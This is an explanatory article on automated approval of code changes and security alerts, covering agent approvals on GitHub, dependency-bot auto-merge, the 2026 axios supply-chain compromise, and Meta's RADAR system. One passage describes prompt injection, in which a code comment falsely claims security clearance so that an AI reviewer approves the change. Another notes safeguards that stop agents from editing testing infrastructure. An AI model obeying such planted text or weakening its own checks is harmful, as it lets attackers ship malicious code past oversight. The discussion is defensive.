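# Automated approval in software pipelines: agents that merge code and bots that close security findings without human review

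## What an approval step does and when it can be automated

An approval step is a point in a software pipeline where work stops until a person or program approves it. Software companies have traditionally had people make two of these decisions: a colleague reads and approves a code change before it enters the product, and an analyst decides that a security warning is harmless before the security team discards it. Some companies now let software make one or both decisions for work they consider low-risk. Increasingly, that software is an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can read files, run tools and act on the results.

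Code review dates back at least to 1976, when Fagan, at IBM, formalised line-by-line inspections in long group meetings. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, describe the lighter practice that followed, which is informal, regular and supported by a tool. *Code Reviewing in the Trenches Understanding Challenges Best Practices and Tool Needs* (2019) reports that almost all teams at Microsoft required a review before anyone could check in code. A few teams made exceptions for trivial changes, and automated approval extends that exception to more changes.

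### The life of a code change

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants the search page to show 30 products instead of 20. The change is one line long, which is not unusual. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google and found that the median change was 24 lines long and more than 10 percent modified only one line.

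The developer opens a pull request, a proposal to change the shared codebase. This starts the continuous integration (CI) checks, which are automated builds, tests and scans. This stage can include an approval step. When Copilot, the coding agent of the code-hosting platform GitHub, proposes a change, the automated workflows wait for a person to press a button, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes the wait.

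Next, a colleague reads the change and comments on it, and the author answers or revises. If the file has a code owner, that person or team must also approve the change. At Google, over 80 percent of changes go through at most one round of comments, and the median review takes less than four hours.

Branch protection enforces these requirements through repository rules that block a merge (adding the change to the shared codebase) until specified checks and approvals are present. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists many rules that administrators can set. They can require a certain number of approvals, have GitHub discard an approval when the author later changes the code, or require someone other than the last person to push code to approve the latest version. By default, people with administrator rights can bypass the rules.

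A merged change has not yet reached every customer. In a staged release, the team first sends the new version to a small share of servers or users, often called a canary, and watches for errors. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) lists a canary among the safeguards that a high-risk change may need, whereas a documentation fix may need far fewer. If the longer search page overloads the shop's database, the team can revert the change, which means undoing it with another change.

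### The life of a security alert

Suppose a monitoring tool detects an employee's account logging in from a country where the company has no office. The tool raises an alert, a warning that an attack may be under way. The alert enters the queue of the security operations centre, the team that watches the company's systems. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how the work is usually divided. Tier 1 analysts triage each alert by deciding whether it is real, how urgent it is and who should handle it. Tier 2 analysts investigate the incidents that need more work.

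In Defender, Microsoft's monitoring product, an alert can be new, in progress or resolved. The analyst also records a verdict, and Microsoft's *Manage incidents* lists three. A true positive is a real threat, a false positive is a technically inaccurate or misleading warning, and "informational, expected activity" is an accurate warning about a harmless event, such as a security test. If the employee turns out to be on a business trip, the third verdict fits and the analyst closes the alert.

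Security findings go through a similar process. A finding is a scanner's report that code, or an outside component it depends on, may contain a vulnerability, which is a weakness someone could exploit. An alert warns of an attack that may already be happening. Security teams tune their detection rules to miss as little as possible, so the rules produce more warnings of both kinds than analysts have time to read. This tempts teams to auto-close items, meaning to close them without a person reading them.

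### Judging, authorising and carrying out

An analyst who clicks "resolve" on a login alert judges that the login was harmless, authorises closing the alert and closes it. A reviewer who approves and merges a pull request likewise judges the change, authorises the merge and carries it out. Software can take over any of these three steps separately.

Auto-merge automates only the merge itself. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, a person with write access turns it on for a pull request, and GitHub merges the change once all required reviews have been given and all required checks have passed. If the rules require a colleague's approval, the pull request waits until the colleague gives it. Auto-merge removes the human decision only where the rules require no human approval or where software can supply the approval.

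Since September 2026 GitHub has offered the second possibility in a public preview. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but this assessment does not count toward the merge requirements. Administrators can also let Copilot submit an approval that does count. This option is off by default, and they can limit it to chosen file paths. Where the rules require only one approval and auto-merge is on, a change to those files can then be merged without a colleague having read it. Meta has made a similar change, which *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes as a move from risk scores that inform reviewers to risk scores that trigger action.

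There is a technical reason for keeping the judgement separate from the authorisation. A reviewer may think that a change has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the company then decides that failures are ten times as costly as it had assumed, it should approve fewer changes, but the 20 percent should stay where it is. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, state the standard rule for the decision:

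reject when p ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

Here p is the probability that the change fails, C_FA is the cost of accepting a bad change, and C_FR is the cost of rejecting a good one. If the two costs are equal, the threshold for p is 50 percent. If accepting a bad change costs ten times as much as rejecting a good one, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Kudum and colleagues tested whether language models maintain this separation. Four models each judged 400 code changes twice, once with equal penalties in the prompt and once with the ten-to-one penalty. Their reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, although the code and the evidence were the same. Some of that movement was noise, because the models' answers also varied when the prompt stayed the same. For one model, the study could not distinguish the prompt's effect from this noise. Under the ten-to-one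 penalty, all four models did worse than rejecting every change would have. The researchers also tried asking the models only for the risk, adding a second model's estimate and having ordinary code apply the threshold. This worked better with equal penalties, but at ten to one it accepted no changes. Half of the test changes were faulty by design, so results would probably be less poor in a normal queue.

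### What human review is for

Most code review comments are about something other than defects. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 14 percent concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29 percent concerned readability, unused code and similar improvements. Yet 44 percent of the 873 programmers they surveyed there ranked finding defects as their first reason for review. Sadowski and colleagues found similar results at Google. Of the 44 developers they asked about a recent review, two said the comments had found a bug, but all 44 considered code review valuable in general.

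Part of that value comes from shared knowledge. An early Google employee introduced code review there mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code, so the knowledge stayed when somebody left.

An approval step also enforces separation of duties, which means the author of a change may not be the only one to approve it. This protects a company against honest mistakes and dishonest employees. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to make changes secretly. GitHub applies a version of the rule to its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who receives a finished change from the agent can approve it, but that approval does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it.

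Finally, approval makes someone answerable for the result. Developers who work with agents differ on how much code they need to read for this. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) still reviews every line and carries "the responsibility for how it runs in production". Another, Steinberger, relies on agents for reviews, tests the product by hand and reads little code himself.

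Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can now serve all the usual goals of review more cheaply than people can. He also argues that people who review agent-written code tend to approve it without real scrutiny, because the code looks right and the tests pass. The second claim is plausible, given how few defects reviewers reported even before agents wrote the code. The first is weaker, because the paper is a position paper without new measurements. It proposes that agents maintain shared knowledge by writing explanations at merge time, which helps only if somebody reads them. AI reviewers also behave differently from human reviewers in practice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers' comments concentrate on defects and code improvement, while human reviewers also ask about intent, discuss testing and point colleagues to existing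 code.

Bhati also questions what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Monperrus accepts that related models may share blind spots. His proposal is narrower than its title suggests, because he would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

### When skipping a review pays

A simple rule captures the economic argument. Skipping a review pays when the harm that the review would have prevented is smaller than the cost of reviewing:

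Δp × L < C

C is the cost of the review, L is the loss from an incident, and Δp is the amount by which the review lowers the probability of that incident. If, for illustration, a review costs 40 dollars and an incident costs 20,000 dollars, the review breaks even at Δp = 40 / 20,000 = 0.002, or one incident prevented in every 500 changes. If it prevents one in 5,000, the company spends 40 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 4 dollars.

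The value of human review depends on how much it reduces the risk of a change, rather than on how risky the change is overall. A risky change may gain little from review if the tests would catch the same faults, or if the reviewer does not understand the code.

Estimates of how much time developers spend on review vary. Monperrus, citing the Google study, writes that it takes 10 to 15 percent of their working hours, but the study measured an average of 3.2 hours a week, about 8 percent of a 40-hour week. The median developer in the study reviewed four changes a week in 2.6 hours, which suggests very roughly 40 minutes per change. A change's author also spends about 60 minutes on average shepherding it through review, according to a Google figure cited by Bhati.

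Δp is much harder to estimate. Many companies start with a trial called shadow mode, in which the system records the decisions it would make without acting on them, and the team compares these with its reviewers' decisions. The comparison shows where the system and the reviewers disagree, but not the defects that both missed. When the break-even point is one incident in 500 changes, a few weeks of data also give little evidence of whether Δp is above or below it.

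Even a good estimate of the average loss, say $20,000, can obscure a rare incident that costs $2 million. The break-even reduction for that incident is one in 50,000 changes, a rate few teams merge enough code to measure. A company that has not yet had its worst incident will tend to set L too low.

The rule also doesn't account for attackers, who choose their changes deliberately. An attacker who knows that small changes to certain files skip review can put malicious code in such a change. GitHub guards against one trick of this kind by switching off auto-merge when someone without write access pushes new code to a pull request. Language models also make prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, a comment in the code might claim that the security team has already cleared the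 change and that the agent should approve it.

Lost understanding builds up more slowly. One unread change hardly matters, but after a year of them there may be parts of the code that no current employee has read. Repairs then take longer, which raises L. Later reviews suffer too. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82 percent of the programmers said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed.

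### Bad merges and wrongly closed alerts

A bad merge tends to get noticed. If the longer search page overloads the database, customers complain, error rates climb and the team reverts the change, perhaps within minutes. But a revert does not restore deleted customer records or make a leaked password secret again, and a merged vulnerability may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

When software closes an alert about a real threat because it judged the threat harmless, nothing breaks at that moment. This false negative can look like success because the queue is shorter, but nobody is looking at the intruder any more. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) therefore treats triage as a cost-sensitive decision, in which a missed attack and a needless investigation carry different weights. The delay before a breach is found and contained can be long, and *CORTEX*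 (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days. Having a human team does not guarantee detection either, and the paper gives the example of the retailer Target, which was breached despite alerts from a security vendor.

A mistaken closure can also affect other alerts. According to Microsoft, resolving an incident (a group of related alerts) in Defender also resolves all its active alerts. Verdicts also help tune later detection, so a wrong one could make the next warning of the same kind less likely. A team can judge its automated merges partly by counting reverts, but there is no similar count for closed alerts. To find out how many were real, analysts have to reopen and reinvestigate a sample, which uses up some of the hours the automation saved.

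## Bots that merge dependency updates

Most software relies on packages that other people wrote, called dependencies. The online shop in the earlier example might use one library to send web requests and another to format prices. Publishers regularly release new versions of these packages to add features, fix bugs or close security holes. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply chain security, calls a dependency stale when a project's settings do not fetch the dependency's latest release. A stale dependency can leave the project open to attacks on publicly known weaknesses.

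Updating dependencies by hand is tedious, so many teams leave it to a bot, the best known being GitHub's Dependabot and Mend's Renovate. Both regularly check package registries, the public sites where developers download packages, and open a pull request when a new version appears. The pull request often changes little more than a version number, which gives a reviewer little to look at, so many teams let it merge automatically if the tests pass and the version change is small.

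A 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin, cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), found that projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without notification tools, although they merged only about a third of those pull requests. Developers worried mainly that updates would break their code, take effort to adapt to and have effects that were hard to understand. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (Alam, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found that the merging of pull requests in nf-core, a collection of pipelines for scientific data analysis, varied with the author's role and the type of automation.

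Merge rates do not show how many of these updates a person read. Tanaka and colleagues also cite a 2023 count by He and colleagues, in which third-party auto-merge tools had merged 8.17 percent of Dependabot's pull requests.

### A typical auto-merge rule

JHipster, an open-source tool that generates starter code for web applications, has a typical rule for dependency updates, which the security company GitGuardian reproduces in *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. When Dependabot proposes moving a library from version 1.14.0 to 1.14.1, for example, the workflow checks that the pull request belongs to JHipster's own repository and that Dependabot opened it, so that strangers cannot use the rule for their own changes.

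The workflow then checks the type of version change. Under semantic versioning, a common numbering convention, the publisher raises the last number for a bug fix (a patch release), the middle number for a new feature that doesn't break existing uses (minor), and the first number for a change that may break them (major). JHipster's rule accepts patch and minor updates and leaves major ones to a person. A team can also restrict automation to certain packages. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* shows a rule that applies only to specific named packages.

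If the update qualifies, the workflow turns on GitHub's auto-merge. Auto-merge waits for a CI check only if the team has marked it as required, so a team that forgets to do this may merge updates whose tests have failed.

Under this rule, the CI checks are the only test of the library's new code, and they cover only the parts they happen to run. The rule is therefore safe only if the version number accurately reflects the change, the tests would fail if the library no longer worked, and the publisher still controls the account that released the update.

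### How often tests catch a faulty update

A minor or patch version number signals that an update should not break existing code, but publishers sometimes include breaking changes by accident. Tanaka and colleagues cite two studies that found such changes in minor and patch releases of Java packages. *BreakGuard* (2026) cites an estimate that about 15 percent of library updates introduce a breaking change. A team that merges only small version changes lowers this risk but still depends on its tests to catch breaking changes.

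Hejderup and Gousios planted artificial faults in the libraries used by 262 Java projects, then ran each project's own tests to see how many they caught. According to *Client--Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025), their earlier study found that the tests detected 47 percent of the faults in direct dependencies and 35 percent in indirect ones (the dependencies of dependencies). A rule that merged any update that passed the tests would therefore have let through more than half of the faults.

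Developers mainly write tests to check their own code, and a test can use a library without detecting that the library's behaviour has changed. The online shop may have a test that confirms that the search page lists 30 products. If a library update garbles accented letters in product names, the page still lists 30 products and the test passes. Code can also hide a fault by ignoring a value the library returns or by suppressing an error.

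The 47 percent figure comes from artificial faults in Java projects, so it is only a rough guide to how tests perform on real updates. Multiplying it by the 15 percent estimate would not give a failure rate, because many breaking changes affect functions that a given project never calls. Still, the result means that a passing test run is weak evidence that an update is harmless. *BreakGuard* proposes having a language model write extra tests for each place where a project uses a library, which could catch more accidental faults. These tests offer less protection against an attacker who leaves the library's normal behaviour intact.

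### The axios compromise of March 2026

Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, is downloaded 101 million times a week, according to Willison (2026) in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*. In March 2026 an attacker took over lead maintainer Jason Saayman's account on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*, Techzine reports that Saayman described an elaborate social engineering campaign by a North Korean group.

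According to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), the attacker published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and 0.30.4, a malicious update to an older release line, at 01:00. Version 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0 but added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, named to resemble a genuine package. Installing that dependency automatically ran a script that downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the machine.

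A researcher at the security company StepSecurity reported the compromise on GitHub at 02:19, but the attacker, who also controlled Saayman's GitHub account, deleted the report. At 03:25 npm replaced plain-crypto-js with a harmless placeholder, and at about 03:40 it removed the malicious axios versions. Version 1.14.1 had been available for about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

Nothing in a rule like JHipster's would have blocked this update, because the version number indicated a patch, the library's own code still worked and the release came from the real maintainer's account. The rule did not check for the warning signs that were present. An automated GitHub workflow had published version 1.14.0, but the attacker published 1.14.1 directly from the account. Willison also noted that the malicious versions had no matching GitHub release and suggested that this could help identify suspicious packages.

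Dependabot made the first update that GitGuardian observed in a public repository, five minutes after the malicious version appeared. The company counted at least 895 public repositories that upgraded to a malicious version and could still examine 527 of them. Of these, 313 received the change through a direct push to a branch and 214 through a pull request. Bots opened 154 of the pull requests, including 111 by Dependabot and 30 by Renovate. Projects merged 95 of the bots' pull requests, and a bot performed the merge in 50 of those cases. In JHipster's repository, Dependabot opened the pull request 40 minutes after the release, and a rule merged it automatically 16 minutes later.

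A person presumably merged the remaining 45 pull requests. Human approval offered little protection in those cases, probably because people rarely scrutinize a routine version change from a familiar bot. The 50 automatic merges account for a small share of the 527 repositories, although some of the direct pushes may have been automatic too.

Whether a bot picked up the malicious version depended largely on when it ran. Daily checks made up 56.2 percent of the schedules that He and colleagues found in Dependabot settings. If daily checks were spread evenly around the clock, about one in seven would fall within a window of 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with about 2 percent of weekly checks spread evenly across the week. Checking less often makes a bot less likely to pick up a short-lived malicious release, but doesn't rule it out.

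### Malicious code that runs before the merge

CI checks can spread this kind of attack. To test an update, the CI system normally installs the new version, and installing axios 1.14.1 was enough to run the attacker's script. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Straßberger, 2026), published on the day of the attack, named Authelia, an open-source login server, as a project whose automatic updates may have run the malicious code in CI. A reviewer who refused to merge the pull request would have kept the bad version out of the product but would not have protected the CI machine, which would already have installed it.

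The damage depends on what the CI run can access. GitGuardian explains that GitHub's ordinary pull request trigger withholds stored secrets, such as passwords, and gives the run read-only access to the repository. Another trigger, pull_request_target, can expose all of those secrets to the malicious code. In the axios case, the attacker's programming error also limited the harm. According to Datadog Security Labs, the Linux version of the malware sent the attacker a list of files and then crashed in the kind of environment CI systems commonly use.

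Some projects installed the malicious version without any pull request. Many projects accept a range of versions, and the package manager, the program that installs dependencies, picks the newest one in that range. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated workflow for signing the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway and required Mac users to update their applications. It said the compromise happened because the workflow referred to code by a changeable label instead of a fixed version and set no minimum age for new packages.

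### Waiting periods for new versions

A minimum age, also called a waiting period or cooldown, makes the bot ignore a new version until it has been public for a set time. This gives security researchers, maintainers or automated scanners time to find a malicious release, and the registry time to remove it, before the bot proposes it. Renovate introduced such a setting in 2019 for a different reason. npm then let publishers withdraw packages within 72 hours, and a project that had already adopted a withdrawn version could stop building.

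GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) announced an optional waiting period for Dependabot in July 2025. Uptake was slow at first, and 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied had adopted the setting by the end of April 2026. Most of those with a general delay chose seven days. One other repository misspelled the setting's name and so had no delay. On 14 July 2026, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a default three-day wait.

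The table applies different waiting periods to axios 1.14.1, which npm removed at about 03:40 on 31 March.

| Waiting period | Earliest possible bot update (UTC) | Malicious version still on npm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 March, 00:21 | Yes |
| 1 hour | 31 March, 01:21 | Yes |
| 24 hours | 1 April, 00:21 | No |
| 3 days | 3 April, 00:21 | No |
| 7 days | 7 April, 00:21 | No |

A four-hour wait would have been enough for axios, and a three-day wait leaves a margin of more than 68 hours. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages, which were also available only briefly, for about two hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a waiting period could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. This evidence is somewhat biased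 towards waiting periods, because such a review cannot include attacks that nobody has discovered.

A waiting period does little against an attacker who is prepared to wait. GitHub's examples are a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer and a compromised build system. A waiting period also depends on someone examining new releases before everyone else installs them. In the axios case, another maintainer and a security company raised the alarm, so detection did not depend only on harm to ordinary users.

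Renovate does not manage indirect dependencies itself, so a package manager may install a brand-new one while updating an older package. Renovate now gives npm a cut-off date that excludes newer packages. But if the project already contains a package newer than that date, npm reports an error and Renovate tries again without the cut-off.

Attackers can also change what an existing version tag points to. Renovate may then use the original release date and accept the new content immediately. GitGuardian found a related problem in the trivy-action compromise of March 2026. Some projects had pinned their workflows to a specific commit for safety, but Renovate updated the pin to a malicious commit.

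A waiting period set in the bot does not cover packages that developers or AI agents install themselves. In one case GitGuardian investigated, a coding agent ran malware by updating an experimental project's dependencies while LiteLLM, a Python package, was compromised. A waiting period set in the package manager can cover these installations too. Several package managers, including pnpm, Yarn, uv and npm, added this feature between September 2025 and February 2026.

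### Urgent security fixes

The same delay is harmful when the new version fixes a serious vulnerability. Suppose the shop's web library has a flaw that lets anyone read customer records, and the publisher announces the flaw and releases a fix at noon on Monday. With a three-day wait, the bot would not propose the fix until noon on Thursday. Until then, attackers would know about the flaw and the shop would still be running the vulnerable version. Willison (2026) identifies this as the one counter-argument to waiting periods.

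Dependabot's default wait applies only to ordinary version updates, and Renovate ignores its minimum release age for security updates, so both bots propose security updates immediately. A team that merges these updates automatically loses the protection of the waiting period and relies on its tests and on the publisher's account being secure.

When projects would otherwise adopt a fix slowly, a bot's speed can matter more than a few days of waiting. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that Java projects adopted security updates opened by bots after 9 days, compared with 89 days for those opened by developers. Bots may not have caused the whole difference, because teams that use them may also be more diligent about updates. The study also found that 41.7 percent of 1,677 adoptions had no linked pull request or issue, so statistics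 on bot pull requests miss many updates.

Even if a bot correctly skips its own waiting period for a security fix, it may propose an update that the package manager will not install. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project that had set pnpm to accept only versions at least 24 hours old. The setting interfered with an urgent security fix, and the team had to add an exception.

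The exemption also works only if the bot can identify a release as a vulnerability fix. If a publisher fixes a flaw without announcing it, the bot delays the release like any other update. In the meantime, an attacker may find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. A developer who learns of the fix can avoid the delay by requesting the update through Renovate's dashboard.

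## Meta: risk scoring that lands changes without a reviewer

Auto-merge rules for dependency updates treat a small version change as a sign of low risk. For ordinary code, Meta instead estimates risk with a model trained on past changes that caused failures. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), lets some changes merge without a human reviewer. Meta engineers call a proposed change a "diff" and merging it "landing".

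Meta built RADAR because its engineers were producing code faster than their colleagues could review it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that diffs per developer rose 51 percent in a year, and Meta attributes more than 80 percent of that increase to AI agents. The diffs that people landed also doubled in size. The share of diffs that reviewers got to within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

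### Diff Risk Score and code freezes

RADAR relies on Diff Risk Score, a model that estimates how likely a diff is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure that affects the running service or its users. Meta developed the score for code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when it used to block most changes because traffic was high or few engineers were around to repair failures.

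Meta first narrowed the code freezes by asking experts to list the risky parts of the codebase. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) checked this method against past data. Holding back every diff that touched the listed files would have blocked 27.3 percent of diffs and prevented 38 percent of incidents. A statistical model that held back the same number of diffs would have prevented 60.8 percent. Its strongest predictor was whether a diff touched a file that an earlier incident-causing diff had also changed.

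In the winter 2023 freeze, the model held back 16 percent of diffs, although developers could land some of these by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, developers landed 42 percent more diffs and incidents fell by 52 percent, which is about two-thirds fewer incidents per landed diff. The comparison has no control group, so other improvements made during the year may explain part of the fall.

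This model used facts about a diff, such as its size and the author's experience, but could not process the code itself. It might flag a diff that only added comments because the file had a bad history. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a language model on past diffs, labeled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 otherwise. The language model predicts the label from a new diff's title, test plan and code, and the probability it assigns to 1 is the risk score.

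The researchers tested the language model on 181,052 later diffs and 305 incidents. When it flagged the riskiest 10 percent of diffs, it caught 42.3 percent of the incidents, compared with 27.9 percent for the statistical model. When each model flagged the riskiest half, the language model caught 88.5 percent and the statistical model 84.6 percent. In August 2025 Meta reported 19 uses for its risk tools. During one partner event in 2024, the score allowed engineers to land more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked.

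Meta uses the score during a freeze to hold back the riskiest diffs, and in RADAR to let the safest ones skip human review. A threshold of P5 admits only the safest 5 percent of diffs, and P50 admits the safest half. The safest half still accounted for about 35 of the 305 incidents in Abreu and colleagues' test.

The score's training data also comes from a period when colleagues normally reviewed code at Meta before deployment, so it estimates the risk that remains after human review. Some kinds of diff may look safe partly because reviewers used to catch their faults, and this protection disappears when reviewers stop reading them.

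### Four routes into RADAR

RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the diff, because this determines which checks apply.

Some diffs come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated function call. If a codemod is deterministic, meaning it follows fixed rules and uses no language model, engineers approve it once and its diffs then skip both the risk score and the AI review. This saves a lot of repeated work, but a flaw that the engineers miss can reach every file the codemod edits.

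Other codemods use a language model to write each edit. Two diffs from the same codemod can then differ in unforeseen ways, so RADAR checks each diff separately.

RACER (Risk-Aware Code Editing and Refactoring) is Meta's AI agent for routine code maintenance. It works from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts with the instructions and limits for one type of task, such as removing unused code or moving to a new framework. RACER makes the change in an isolated environment, runs its verification steps and submits a diff. At the time of the study, it landed about 3,000 diffs a week, 59 percent of them without human revisions.

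Diffs by human authors face the strictest risk threshold. The table shows the main requirements for each route.

| Source of the diff | AI review of each diff | Usual risk threshold | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | No | None | Approval of the codemod itself |
| AI-generated codemod | Yes | Safest 20% | Review of the codemod's configuration |
| RACER runbook | Yes | Safest 20%, or 50% if allowlisted | 60-day record, daily cap, not on the denylist |
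| Human author | Yes | Safest 5% | Eligible author, no blocklisted files or phrases |

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. In the paper's example, "OrgA" has a threshold for bot diffs so loose that the score has practically no effect and the AI reviewer has to do the sorting. But the paper also lists the 20 and 50 percent thresholds for OrgA, so it is unclear which bots the looser setting covers.

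### Limits on individual runbooks

RADAR checks each RACER runbook's record over the previous 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its diffs. It must also have landed a minimum number of diffs, so a new runbook's diffs need human review at first. RADAR can therefore block an edit from a runbook with a history of reverts and let an identical edit from another runbook proceed.

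Runbooks with strong records can join an allowlist, which raises their risk threshold from the safest 20 percent to the safest 50 percent. This assumes that past performance predicts future performance. That assumption could fail if engineers edit the prompt, Meta replaces the underlying model or the runbook moves to a less familiar part of the codebase.

Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs. Meta introduced the caps mainly to keep one runbook from flooding the queue of changes waiting to land, but they also limit how many bad diffs a faulty runbook can land in a day. The higher caps offer less protection, since 2,000 bad diffs would take far longer to find and undo than ten.

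A denylist permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with specific words in their names, including "test", so that agents don't change the testing infrastructure without human oversight. A careless change there could weaken the checks on every later diff. This filter is crude, since it would miss a runbook that edits tests but whose name contains none of these words.

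Meta can also pause automation for any use that triggers a safety incident. This stops further diffs from landing, but engineers still have to find and revert the faulty ones that landed earlier.

### From static rules to landing

Suppose a RACER runbook proposes to delete an unused function. If the runbook meets the requirements above, RADAR applies static rules, which check facts such as a file's location without interpreting the code. These rules exclude open-source code, code that requires additional reviews and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. RADAR then compares the diff's risk score with the runbook's threshold.

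Next, a language model reads the diff and sorts the edits into categories. The safe ones include removing unused code, formatting, adding tests or log messages, and reorganising code without changing what it does. The model also looks for risk signals, such as a logic error, a security flaw, slower performance or a large structural change. It can approve the diff only if it places every edit in a safe category, finds no risk signal and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

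The deleted function would probably pass. The online shop's change from 20 to 30 search results is harder to classify, because it is tiny but alters what customers see and how much work the database does. The paper's general description of the reviewer seems to exclude it, since every edit must fall into a safe category. According to the paper's account of bot diffs, however, the reviewer can approve functional changes that it assesses as correct and low-risk.

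The confidence score is the model's rating of its own judgement. Meta doesn't report how often diffs scoring 8 or higher turn out to be faulty, so the score gives little information about the reviewer's error rate.

The last check before landing is deterministic validation, which the paper describes only briefly. Such checks, like builds and tests, apply fixed rules and do not depend on a language model's output. RACER retries its work when a build, test or code analysis fails, and human-written diffs need an acceptable CI status.

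If a bot's diff fails any stage, RADAR sends it to a human reviewer. An approved bot diff lands after a configurable waiting period unless a person rejects it first. The delay is only useful if someone looks at the diff before it lands.

### Human-written diffs and deferred review

For diffs by human authors, RADAR decides separately whether the code can land now and whether a colleague needs to read it afterwards.

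The first decision depends partly on the author. Software engineers and their managers, data engineers and data scientists are eligible, as is anyone who has committed more than 10 diffs in the past year. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding to failures. This makes it more likely that someone who knows the code will be available if it breaks.

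The diff must be finished, must not have been rejected before and must not contain certain phrases or touch certain files. It must also pass the AI review and fall within the safest 5 percent, or within another threshold the organisation has chosen. If it meets these requirements, RADAR marks it as verified. The author can then land it immediately, and a colleague reviews it later.

RADAR next applies stricter criteria to the verified diff. If the diff meets them, RADAR waives the deferred review, and no other person has to read the code. The paper does not list the stricter criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer diffs that meet them are than those that still get a deferred review. The diff's author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer.

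In a deferred review, a colleague still learns how the code works and may notice a mistake, but by then the mistake may have reached users.

### Volume, approval rate and speed

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs, as many as 25,000 in a day, and landed 331,720 of them, or 62 percent. These figures show that automated approval can work at a large scale, but Meta does not break them down by source. Diffs produced by deterministic codemods never reach the AI reviewer, so if they make up many of the landed diffs, the figures are weaker evidence about that reviewer.

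During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which doubled the share of diffs that met it. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31 percent of eligible diffs, and 26.31 percent of diffs passed the verification step. The paper does not give the rates from before the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Meta also concludes that the looser threshold did not reduce safety. But the paper gives revert and incident rates for all 535,290 diffs together, not separately for the periods before and after the threshold changed. The combined rates could hide a rise in incidents among the newly admitted diffs. The researchers acknowledge that Meta may also have changed the models, the validation rules or the mix of automated sources at around the same time.

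The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a diff to closing it. A time cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the researchers may have divided the time saved by RADAR's shorter time. In that case, a diff that took 10 hours with RADAR would have taken 43 hours with human review, a reduction of about 77 percent. If they instead meant that human review took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be about 70 percent. The paper does not give the underlying times or the formula.

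The other speed measure, review wall time, is the time a diff spends waiting for review and under review. Its median was 35 percent lower with RADAR, a surprisingly small drop if software replaced the reviewer and the total time fell by 70 percent or more. One possible explanation is that RADAR's diffs were simpler and needed less rework by their authors, which would shorten the total time under any kind of review.

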